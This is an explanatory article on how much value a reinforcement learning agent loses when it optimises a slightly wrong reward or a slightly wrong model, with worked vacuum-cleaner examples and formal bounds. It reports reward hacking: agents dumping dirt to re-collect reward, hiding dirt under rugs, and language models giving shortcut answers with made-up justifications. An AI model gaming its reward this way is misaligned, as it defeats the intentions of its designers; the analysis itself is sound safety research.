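# How much value is lost when a reinforcement learning agent optimises the wrong reward

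## Reward, value and the loss from optimising the wrong reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward that designers write down, or learn from human judgements, is usually an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and is called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* expresses what they want, whether or not anyone can write it out in full. An agent can score very well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, and there is now a fair amount of theory and experiment on how badly it can score.

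A standard example is a vacuum-cleaning agent rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up. Russell and Norvig (1995) wrote in a footnote to their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. They also noted that a designer might choose this reward because weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of a later edition, the agent spends an eight-hour shift repeatedly cleaning up the same dirt and dumping it back on the floor. The chapter recommends rewarding the state of the floor instead, for example with one point per clean square per time step. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) retells the story as a case of a machine that meets its formal requirement but does something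 nobody wants.

A trained agent will do much the same. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The proxy reward came from a simulated sensor that counted cells with no visible dirt, and the true reward counted loads delivered to the bin. An agent trained only on the proxy scored 23 out of 24 on it but 0 out of 4 on the true reward, because it covered the dirt with rugs. Osei also ran two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while the one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Nobody could have told the two policies apart from their sensor readings alone. The training result comes from a single layout, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

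People worried about this kind of failure long before the experiments. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, traces the concern to King Midas and to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they want. The quantitative version reached AI safety in 2015, in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a list of open problems to which many people at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, contributed. Its ethics section includes the question "How can we best estimate the loss implications of errors in learned ethical content?" Answering it requires definitions of loss and error, and the vacuum cleaner example is enough to define both.

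### The vacuum cleaner as a Markov decision process

Researchers write problems of this kind as Markov decision processes. If the vacuum cleaner's world is a single square of floor, the process has two *states*, dirty floor and clean floor, and three *actions*: suck, dump and wait. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Sucking turns a dirty floor clean with probability 1, dumping turns a clean floor dirty with probability 1, and every other choice leaves the floor as it was. The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The proxy reward, R, is 1 for sucking when the floor is dirty and 0 otherwise. The true reward, R*, is 1 for every step that begins with a clean floor.

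The last term to define is the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that weights each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 on the next step and 0.81 on the step after. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), called the *effective horizon*, which is 10 in this example.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its *value* under a reward function is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

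V(π; R) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards R pays step by step. Starting from a dirty floor with γ = 0.9, three policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Value under the proxy R | Value under the true reward R* |
|---|---|---|
| Suck once, then wait | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Suck, dump, suck, dump, … | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Never suck | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the proxy takes the second row, because dumping is the only way to earn the reward for sucking again. The designers wanted the first. *Value loss*, which many papers call regret, is the best value anyone could have achieved under the true reward minus the value the agent achieves under it:

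Loss(π) = max over π′ of V(π′; R*) − V(π; R*)

For the vacuum cleaner, the loss is 9.00 − 4.74 = 4.26. The proxy value of 5.26 is not part of this calculation, because a high proxy score affects the loss only through the policy it leads the agent to adopt.

An agent can therefore optimise a wrong reward and lose no value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) has an example with a robot and three rooms. Suppose a clean attic is really worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, while the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy is wrong about two rooms, yet it never ranks a cleaning plan above one that is truly better. If the kitchen were really worth 3, the proxy would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, even though the true values are 2.5 and 3. A robot with time for only one of those two plans would then lose 0.5 by following the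 proxy, but a robot with time for all three rooms would still lose nothing.

### Wrong reward, wrong model, poor optimisation

Two other faults can cause value loss even when the reward is right. An agent often does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them, which Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as the usual case. These estimates form the agent's *learned model*. The *transition error* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and real probabilities of each next state (the total variation distance). Suppose the vacuum cleaner has the true reward, but its learned model gives sucking only a 0.8 chance of working. The transition error is 0.2 and the loss is zero, because sucking and then waiting is still the best plan. If the learned model gives sucking no chance of working, the transition error is 1. Every action then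 looks equally worthless from a dirty floor, and an agent that chooses to wait loses all 9 points.

The other fault is imperfect optimisation. An agent with the right reward and model may still choose badly because it had too little training or computation. If the vacuum cleaner dumps by mistake on one clean step in ten and otherwise acts correctly, its value falls from 9 to 8.26, a loss of 0.74. These figures can't be used to rank the faults, because each depends on the size of the error assumed.

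Researchers classify these faults in slightly different ways. Russell and his co-authors distinguish a false assumption about the environment, which is an error in the model, from an erroneous requirement, which is an error in the reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sort accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first case, the designer writes down the wrong objective. In the second, the designer knows the right objective but can consult it only rarely, so the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. In the third, the objective is right but the system has poor data or too weak a model. For measuring loss, the second case counts as a wrong reward, because the agent optimises a reward extrapolated from too few judgements. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*,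 come closest to the division used here, treating inaccurate utility, inaccurate beliefs about the environment and suboptimal choice separately. They add a fourth fault, a wrong discount factor, which the definition of value loss above rules out by using the same γ throughout.

It is harder in experiments than in theory to separate the faults of the reward from the faults of the training. The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and score the resulting policy by the true reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that this takes a lot of computation and mixes the two kinds of fault. They can even cancel out. If a vacuum cleaner trained on the dirt-collected proxy never discovers the dump action, it will suck up the dirt once and stop, with no loss under the true reward. A tester who saw only that agent would conclude that the reward was sound.

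### Two measures of how wrong a reward is

Predicting value loss requires a measure of the error in the reward itself, and two are common. The *uniform error* is the largest gap between the proxy and the true reward over all situations. The *average error* is the gap averaged over a stated distribution of situations, typically the data used to check the proxy. The table gives made-up rewards for a cleaner with four states and two candidate proxies.

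| State | True reward | Proxy A | Error of A | Proxy B | Error of B | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Light dust | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Heavy dirt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Dirt under the rug | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

On the test data, proxy A has an average error of 0.06 (0.5 × 0.1 plus 0.01 × 1.0) and proxy B has 0.10, so anyone choosing by average error would pick A. But A's uniform error is ten times B's, 1.0 against 0.1. Uniform error is the better guide here, because proxy B ranks all four states correctly despite being wrong about the reward in each, while proxy A ranks the state with dirt under the rug highest.

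An agent that optimises A will therefore seek out the one state that hardly appeared in the test. Suppose it ends up spending 90 per cent of its time there, 4 per cent on a clean floor and 3 per cent in each of the other two states. Although the proxy hasn't changed, its average error over the states the agent now visits is 0.90, fifteen times the figure from the test. The agent's true reward averages 0.06 per step, compared with 1 on a clean floor. Skalse and his co-authors point out that, in general, accuracy on a test set holds for the distribution behind that test set, and optimising the reward shifts the distribution. *Coverage* is how well the test data represent what the optimised policy does. It was poor here because the test hardly included the state where proxy A was wrong.

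Average error is more practical than uniform error because people can estimate it from a sample, whereas measuring uniform error requires knowing the worst case, including states nobody has thought of. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths, but the reward she specifies gives arbitrary values on lava, and the robot drives through it. The 2015 survey describes a similar difficulty for learned ethics, because a far more capable system would have actions and plans available that the systems used for testing did not, so its values would have to generalise in ways that no one could test in reality.

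### Losses as a share of attainable value

The vacuum cleaner's loss of 4.26 is hard to interpret by itself. If a clean floor earned 10 points instead of 1, the same policy in the same world would lose 42.6. Alexander Turner notes this problem in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which policies are best, but it multiplies every regret by ten. Errors in the reward are hard to interpret for the same reason. An error of 0.1 is negligible if rewards go up to 100, but as large as the maximum reward if they only go up to 0.1.

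Dividing the loss by the best attainable value looks like the natural repair, and it does deal with multiplication. It fails when someone adds a constant. Give the vacuum cleaner one extra point on every step, whatever it does, and every policy gains 10. The best value becomes 19 and the achieved value 14.74. The loss is still 4.26, but as a fraction of the best value it has dropped from 47 to 22 per cent, though nothing in the agent's behaviour or the designers' preferences has changed. Turner therefore divides by the distance between the best and the worst attainable values:

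Share lost = (best value − achieved value) / (best value − worst value)

That gives 4.26/9, or 47 per cent, with or without the extra point. A share of 0 means the agent did as well as possible, and 1 means as badly as possible. Skalse and his co-authors scale regret by the same range. Using another reference point, such as how things stood before the agent acted, can change the conclusion.

Many theoretical papers simply fix rewards between 0 and 1 from the start, so that no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ). Tětek and his co-authors do this, and they advise reading losses relative to that ceiling or to the maximum attainable in the particular case, because raw losses at different discount factors are not comparable. In the vacuum cleaner example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the raw loss from 4.26 to 49.25, but the share of value lost rises only from 47 to just under 50 per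 cent.

The ceiling and the attainable range can differ widely, however, and then the choice between them matters a great deal. Van Roy gives an example with three states, scored by average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The reward is 0 in a common state, −1 at a stepping stone, and a large amount M at a goal beyond the stepping stone. The agent can move or stay, but leaving the common state takes a very long time, and each visit to the goal sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is always to keep moving. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives M/20, as a designer might choose to encourage progress. Under this proxy, an agent does better by staying on the stepping stone and collecting M/20 on every step than by making rare visits to the goal. Its true reward is then −1 per step, and no policy does worse.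 When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the uniform error is only about 0.05, yet the agent loses 100 per cent of the attainable value. Such a small error can do this because the agent can reach the goal so seldom that even the best policy averages only a small fraction of M.

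## The loss when the reward is slightly wrong everywhere

Van Roy's agent lost all the reward it could have attained, but that was less than about 0.1 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. No proxy with the same uniform error could have caused a larger loss. If a proxy is within ε of the true reward in every situation, the policy that scores best under the proxy falls short of the best possible value by at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 2ε per step when the score is an average. This bound is the simplest reason to expect a slightly wrong reward to do only modest harm, and its proof takes two steps.

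### Why the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ)

Take any fixed policy π. It passes through the same situations with the same probabilities whichever reward function scores it, so its two values differ only through the rewards themselves. Those differ by at most ε on each step, and discounting shrinks the later differences:

|V(π; R) − V(π; R*)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a policy's value under the proxy reward differs from its true value by at most 1, while no policy can have a value above 100.

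An agent has to choose between policies, though, and the proxy can misjudge both sides of the comparison. Write π* for the best policy under the true reward and π_R for the best under the proxy. Tětek and colleagues link the two with a chain of inequalities:

V(π*; R*) − ε/(1−γ) ≤ V(π*; R) ≤ V(π_R; R) ≤ V(π_R; R*) + ε/(1−γ)

Reading from the left, the proxy underrates π* by at most ε/(1−γ), it scores π_R at least as high as π*, and it overrates π_R by at most ε/(1−γ). Rearranging the two ends gives

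Loss(π_R) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

The factor of 2 arises because the proxy can score the worse policy too high and the better one too low. For example, a policy worth 98 ties with one worth 100 if the proxy scores both at 99.

Of the two misjudgements, overrating is harder to avoid. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a version of the bound for any choice made by maximising a proxy for the real objective. The bound guarantees a small loss only if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't badly underrate, and no option that it badly overrates. They therefore recommend scoring policies pessimistically when their value is uncertain. If the proxy never overrates anything, the bound halves to ε/(1−γ).

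Adding the same amount to every reward, like the vacuum cleaner's extra point, doesn't change the loss, so the bound depends on how much the errors vary. If the errors range from a to b, the loss is at most (b−a)/(1−γ). For errors between −ε and ε, this bound is 2ε/(1−γ).

A homework sheet from the University of Washington's *CSE 542* (2026), a course on the statistics of reinforcement learning, contains a bound that looks almost identical but is much weaker in practice. It concerns *action values*, the value of taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards. If an agent picks actions using estimates of these values that are off by up to η, its loss is at most 2η/(1−γ). A reward error of ε can shift action values by as much as ε/(1−γ), and substituting this for η gives 2ε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 200 points, twice the 100 points available. The direct proof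 gives a bound a hundred times smaller because it counts each step's reward error only once, whereas arbitrary errors in action values can cause a new loss at every step.

### The worst case, and errors at random

Improving the bound requires further assumptions. Tětek and his co-authors show this with an environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 1−2ε. The proxy scores both at 1−ε, an error of ε for each, so an agent optimising it has no reason to prefer the better action. If the agent always takes the worse one, it loses 2ε per step, or 2ε/(1−γ) in total.

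The loss can be close to the bound even when the agent has no tie to break. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0.981, and proxy rewards of 0.990 and 0.991. The error is still at most 0.01, but the proxy now gives the worse action the higher reward. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 1.9 points, against a bound of 2.

The bound of 2 points is 2 per cent of the 100-point ceiling. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the bound to 20 points and the ceiling to 1,000, so the share is still 2 per cent. As a share of the ceiling 1/(1−γ), the bound is 2ε for any horizon. It is about the same share of what the best policy can earn if that policy earns close to 1 on every step, as in the two-action example. If the best policy averages only 0.1 per step, the bound is a fifth of what it can earn.

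The bound is also uninformative once ε reaches 0.5, because it is then at least as large as the maximum possible loss. The vacuum cleaner's dirt-collected proxy has a uniform error of 1, the largest possible on this scale, because it gives a reward of 0 for a clean floor whose true reward is 1.

One might hope that random errors would cancel out over many steps. They do not, because the agent chooses after the errors are in place and takes whichever action looks better. Tětek and his co-authors keep the same two actions but let the proxy err up or down by ε at random, independently for each action and situation, with scores capped at 1. The better action then scores 1 or 1−ε, and the worse one 1−ε or 1−3ε. They tie one time in four. If the agent takes the worse action whenever they tie, it loses 2ε on a quarter of its steps, an expected total of

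ε/(2(1−γ))

This is a quarter of the worst case, or 0.5 points out of 100 with the usual numbers. The result comes from a single construction and an agent that breaks ties badly. If the agent tossed a coin at each tie, the loss would halve.

Random errors cause a larger loss when the agent has more actions to choose from. If the agent has ten inferior actions instead of one, each truly worth slightly more than 1−2ε, the proxy still underrates the best action half the time. When it does, it almost always overrates at least one of the ten, and the agent chooses an inferior action. The expected loss is now close to ε per step, twice as much as before, and doesn't depend on ties. Buckman and his co-authors expect this pattern to be common where agents learn from limited data, because good policies are rare and most policies are poorly measured, so the one that looks best is likely to be a bad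 one that the estimates overrate.

### Large changes in behaviour, small changes in value

None of this limits how far the agent's behaviour can change. Suppose a delivery robot can use either of two corridors. Their true rewards are 1.00 and 0.99 per step, but the proxy scores them at 0.995 and 0.996. The robot will use the wrong corridor on every trip, but lose only 1 per cent of the value.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that changing the reward by at most ε moves the optimal action values by at most ε/(1−γ), so the values change smoothly, but the optimal policy can jump. Where two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only optimal action. The proof raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount, then derives a reward function that produces exactly those values. This function differs from the original reward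 by less than twice that amount. If the policy had been choosing evenly among ten tied actions, nine-tenths of its probability moves at once. The jump cannot happen if the best action is unique in every state and stays unique under small changes to the reward. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness makes the policy change smoothly, though it then earns less reward.

Xu uses the result to explain failures of language models trained by reinforcement learning. If the reward checks only the final answer, a sound derivation and a shortcut with a made-up justification can score the same, and a slight extra term in the reward then determines which one the model produces. The bound still holds when such a tiny change ruins the reasoning, because it applies to the distance between the proxy and the true reward, not between two proxies that are both far from it. If people care about sound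 reasoning, the true reward distinguishes the two answers, and a proxy that scores them equally has an error in proportion to how much people care.

Decisions somewhat off the best one often lose little value. Decision analysts v. Winterfeldt and Edwards made this point in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), where they called maxima "inevitably quite flat". In reinforcement learning, the relevant quantity is the *action gap*, the difference between the highest and second-highest action values in a state. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that an agent is likely to confuse the two actions when the gap is small, but loses little value by doing so. When the gap is large, the mistake would lose a lot of value but is unlikely.

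### When the agent loses nothing

The agent loses nothing if every suboptimal policy falls short of the best value by more than 2ε/(1−γ). The bound limits the agent's shortfall to that amount, so its policy must be optimal. The comparison has to leave out policies that act at random, because a policy that takes a bad action once in a million steps falls short by almost nothing. Comparing only policies that always take the same action in the same state is enough, since a finite decision process always has an optimal policy of that kind.

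For the vacuum cleaner starting on a dirty floor with γ = 0.9, the next best of these policies is endless sucking and dumping, which falls short of the best by 4.26. The agent will therefore clean the floor and leave it clean under any proxy with a uniform error below 0.213. The exact limit is slightly higher, at about 0.237. With that much error, a proxy can make dumping worthwhile by giving too little reward when the floor stays clean and too much for both dumping and sucking.

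A version of this condition applies to each state separately. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if no action value shifts by more than η, the best action can change only in states where the action gap is 2η or less. Since Xu shows that a reward error of ε shifts action values by at most ε/(1−γ), the best action stays the same in every state where the gap exceeds 2ε/(1−γ). This guarantee holds even if other states contain near-ties.

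The state-by-state condition can be far more demanding, however. On a dirty floor, sucking at once is worth 9.0 and waiting a step before sucking is worth 8.1. This gap of 0.9 guarantees the right choice only if ε is below 0.045. With γ = 0.99 the gap is 0.99 and the permitted error drops below 0.005, while the condition on whole policies still allows 0.246. One mistaken step loses about the same amount however long the horizon is, but the possible error in the action values grows with the horizon. The loss from repeating the mistake forever grows just as fast. The state-by-state guarantee may also seldom apply to agents built on neural networks. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports that these agents' action gaps are often quite small, so minor changes in the values can switch the preferred action.

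### Large errors that keep the best option on top

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an agent can sometimes choose perfectly even when its errors are far too large to meet either. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study this for agents whose reward model is too simple to fit the true rewards. These agents keep observing the true rewards and fail only to represent them, which is a different fault from a designer writing down the wrong reward. The paper is still relevant because it shows what a wrong estimate has to get right for the agent to choose well.

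Their main setting is the *bandit*, a decision problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the reward. In their example, two options have rewards of 20 and 3, but the agent's model assumes that the first reward is always three times the second. It estimates the rewards as 3θ and θ, where θ is the only number it fits. Data from the first option alone gives a θ of about 6.7, data from the second alone gives 3, and any mixture gives a value in between. For every such θ, the model is off by at least 2.75 on one of the options, but it still ranks the first option higher.

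Suppose the options now pay 20 and 18. The model is off by at least 8.5, more than four times the true difference of 2, so the gap condition fails badly. The agent still picks the first option, because θ is positive whatever data it sees. If the payoffs were 18 and 20, the agent would always pick the wrong option and lose 2 points each time. It is therefore hard to predict from the size of the error whether the agent will choose correctly.

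Banerjee and Gopalan call the favourable cases the *robust observation region*. This is the set of true payoffs for which the fitted model ranks the truly best option first, however often the agent has sampled each one. In the two-option example, it includes every case where both payoffs are positive and the first is larger. Real payoffs are noisy, so the proofs also require the true payoffs to lie inside the region with some margin. The total loss of two standard algorithms then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. One algorithm tries options at random with a probability that shrinks over time, and the other, LinUCB, favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. This guarantee does not extend outside the region, and earlier work had already found bandits in which a misfit of size ρ makes LinUCB lose an amount proportional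 to ρ on every round.

The result extends to Markov decision processes with a fixed number of stages, for an agent that fits action values backwards from the last stage using data from a fixed policy. Whenever the fitted values for the next stage pick the right actions, the fit for the present stage must do so too, in every state, even if the frequencies in the data shift by up to some δ. If this condition holds and there are enough episodes, the agent finds an optimal policy with high probability, even if its fitted values are very inaccurate. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 stages, δ = 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires about 53,000 episodes.

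Checking these conditions requires knowing the true rewards, so they explain why a badly fitting model sometimes works but can't be used to show in advance that one will. The 2ε/(1−γ) bound requires only a limit on the error.

### What the bound assumes

That limit has to hold in every situation the agent could reach, including those it has never visited, because optimisation may lead it to them. One large overestimate is enough to break the guarantee. For proxy A in the earlier table, only the error for dirt under the rug matters.

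The proof also assumes that the agent optimises the proxy perfectly in the real environment. If the policy's value under the proxy is below the optimum by some amount, the loss bound grows by the same amount. Tětek and his co-authors show that errors in a learned model add a separate term. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which analyses agents that plan with a model learned from data, has the same 2ε/(1−γ) term for reward error alongside its terms for model error.

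Finally, treating ε as a small fraction only makes sense if rewards have a fixed range and ordinary choices make a real difference within it. Suppose ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1, but one rare disaster earns −1,000. A proxy accurate to 1 per cent of the full range can be wrong by 10 points on any step, which is enough to reverse every ordinary choice. The agent could avoid the disaster but earn nothing on all the other steps, and its loss would still be within the bound.

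## The loss when the learned model of the environment is wrong

An agent with the right reward can still lose nearly everything because its learned model is slightly wrong. With γ = 0.99, a uniform reward error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 2 points out of 100, but a transition error of 0.01 can cause a loss of 99. Most analyses of model error start from the *simulation lemma*, which dates back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted algorithms that learn to act almost optimally in an unknown environment, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and the effective horizon. Such an algorithm must determine when its estimated model is accurate enough to plan with, and the lemma makes this possible by converting errors in the model into errors in value.

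### The simulation lemma

The lemma concerns one fixed policy. Let V be the true value the policy collects from a given state onwards, and let V̂ be the value the agent calculates from its proxy reward and learned model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is within ε_R of the true reward everywhere. Let ε_T be the largest sum, in any state, of the absolute differences between the learned and real next-state probabilities, so the transition error is at most ε_T/2. Kearns and Singh originally bounded the error in each probability separately. Later work bounded the sum instead, as Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

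A policy's value is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the state it reaches next. Subtracting the agent's calculation from the true value and regrouping gives

V − V̂ = (R* − R) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

Here P and P̂ are the real and learned transition probabilities, and PV is the average value of the next state under P. Let D be the largest misjudgement, |V − V̂|, in any state. The reward gap R* − R is at most ε_R. The model shifts at most ε_T/2 of the probability from some next states to others, and no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ) above another, so (P − P̂)V is at most ε_T/(2(1−γ)). Finally, P̂(V − V̂) is an average of misjudgements that are no larger than D. Together these limits give

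D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

When γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.01 and the transition error is 0.01 (so ε_T = 0.02), the reward term is 1 point and the transition term is 99 points.

The transition term is so much larger because it contains the effective horizon twice. An error in the reward affects the estimated payoff of one step, and it can add up over about 100 steps. An error in a transition probability affects the estimate of where the policy will be next, and therefore of everything it earns from then on, which can be up to 100 points. That larger error can also recur on each of the 100 steps.

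An agent that plans ahead will assign nearly zero value to a dead end with no reward, even if it optimises a proxy with a small uniform error, because the proxy reward there stays within ε_R of zero on every later step. But if the learned model leaves out the small chance of falling into that dead end, the agent can't account for the risk. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead: the effect of a transition error can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the effect of a reward error grows in proportion to it.

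### Counting each mistake only once

For a transition error of 0.02, the lemma allows a misjudgement of 198 points, which is impossible when every policy is worth between 0 and 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to double counting, because the lemma counts probability that the model has already misplaced as if it could be misplaced again. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability on every step, the lemma counts 100 per cent as misplaced after 100 steps and 200 per cent after 200.

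Their proof therefore tracks the *overlap* between the real and learned distributions. This is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the real and learned probabilities of being in that state after t steps. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps it is at least (1−ε_T/2)^t. With a transition error of 0.01, at least 37 per cent is left after 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200.

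Within the overlap, the agent can only be wrong about the reward, by at most ε_R per step. Outside it, the policy might really earn 1 where the model predicts 0. The misjudgement on step t is therefore at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_T/2)^t, and adding up the discounted steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

For a transition error of 0.01 and no reward error, Lobel and Parr's bound is 49.7 points, while the older lemma gives 99. The two bounds almost agree when the error is very small, and at 0.0001 they are 0.98 and 0.99. Lobel and Parr show that the older lemma is the best possible linear approximation to their bound.

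The bound cannot be improved without extra assumptions, as a two-state example shows. In the real environment, the first state gives a reward of 1 on every step forever and the second gives 0 forever. The learned model gives the first state a reward of 1−ε_R and a chance of ε_T/2 per step of moving to the second. The error in the first state's estimated value then equals the bound exactly. With no reward error, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of moving per step, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 50.3. The agent would get the same estimate from the correct model with a discount factor of 0.9801, so the modelling error roughly halves the effective horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the bound's tightness that better guarantees must come from changing what the model is trained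 to get right, rather than from sharper proofs.

### Reward error and model error side by side

A misjudged value is not yet a lost one. In the two-state example the agent has nothing to choose between, so it loses nothing. When it does have a choice, the loss is at most twice the misjudgement, for the same reason as with a wrong reward. With the right reward and a transition error of at most ε,

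Loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε))

Tětek and colleagues prove this by running the real environment and the model side by side, using the same random numbers as far as possible. The two diverge with a probability of at most ε per step, and the proof allows for the largest possible loss after that. Mastin and Jaillet (2012) had already derived the same formula in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* by working backwards from the last step. In their recursion, the misplaced share ε of the probability incurs the largest possible error, and only the remaining 1−ε carries over the errors of later steps. The original lemma's recursion lacks that factor of 1−ε.

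The bound for a wrong reward was 2ε/(1−γ). Dividing the model bound by it gives

γ/(1−γ(1−ε))

which is about 50 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The ratio depends heavily on the horizon. The table gives each bound as a share of the ceiling 1/(1−γ), with an error of 0.01 in either the reward or the transitions.

| γ | Effective horizon | Bound for reward error | Bound for transition error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
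| 0.9 | 10 | 2% | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2% | 32% | 16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2% | 99.5% | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2% | over 100% | 91 |

The model bound in the last row is uninformative because no agent can lose more than 100 per cent. It becomes informative when the error is smaller. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 points for the reward and 18 points for the model.

The comparison also needs an example of an agent that loses this much, because a large bound doesn't prove that large losses happen. Tětek and his co-authors describe an agent that receives 1 point per step until its first failure and nothing afterwards. One action never fails and the other fails 2 per cent of the time, but the agent's model gives both a failure rate of 1 per cent. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about 66 of the 100 points it could have earned. They claim only that the bound is tight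 up to a factor of 2.

Mastin and Jaillet give an example in which the loss exactly equals their bound, for a problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The agent chooses once between two paths. Each step of the good path has a small chance of a jackpot, which the model replaces with an equal chance of ruin. On the bad path the model makes the opposite mistake. Both paths then appear to be worth half the good path's true value, and a tiny immediate reward makes the agent choose the bad one. With an error of 0.01 and at most 100 points available, the agent loses 73 points, the full value of the good path.

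They note that similar examples exist with discounting, and one is easy to build. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 must choose between two jobs that start on the next step. One pays 1 per step forever, and the other never pays. In the model, from the moment of choice, the good job has a 1 per cent chance per step of ending permanently, and the worthless one has a 1 per cent chance per step of becoming a permanent job at full pay. The model's values are 49.3 for the good job and 49.7 for the worthless one, so the agent takes the worthless job and loses all 99 units of discounted reward it could have earned. The bound is 99.5.

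### Turning model error into reward error

The simulation lemma's proof contains a more exact way to compare the two errors. Suppose the agent has the true reward. The real value of a policy satisfies V = R* + γPV, and adding and subtracting γP̂V turns this into

V = [R* + γ(P − P̂)V] + γP̂V

This is the equation for the policy's value in the learned model, with the reward in square brackets in place of R*. An agent that uses R* with the wrong model therefore calculates the same value as if it had a perfect model of a world with transitions P̂, but had left γ(P − P̂)V out of its reward. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a lecture for the University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, writes the resulting misjudgement as

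Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

where Q and Q̂ are the real and calculated action values, and multiplying by (I − γP̂)⁻¹ adds up the missing reward over all the steps that the model predicts.

A transition error is equivalent to a reward error of at most γ times the transition error times the spread in value between the next states that the model confuses. With γ = 0.99 and a spread of the full 100 points, a transition error of 0.01 is equivalent to a reward error of up to 0.99, almost the entire range of rewards. If the next states differ by only 1 point, the equivalent reward error is at most 0.0099, so transition and reward errors of the same size matter about equally.

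In the vacuum cleaner example, the learned model gave sucking a 0.8 chance of working when it always works. With γ = 0.9, a clean floor is worth 10 and a dirty floor 9, because the agent can clean it on the next step. The missing reward is 0.9 × 0.2 × (10 − 9) = 0.18 for each suck on a dirty floor, and the agent values the dirty floor at 8.78 instead of 9. Now suppose the model instead omits a 0.2 chance that the machine falls down the stairs and breaks. The two outcomes are worth 10 and 0, so a transition error of the same size is equivalent to a reward error of 1.8, which is larger than any reward the machine can earn in a step.

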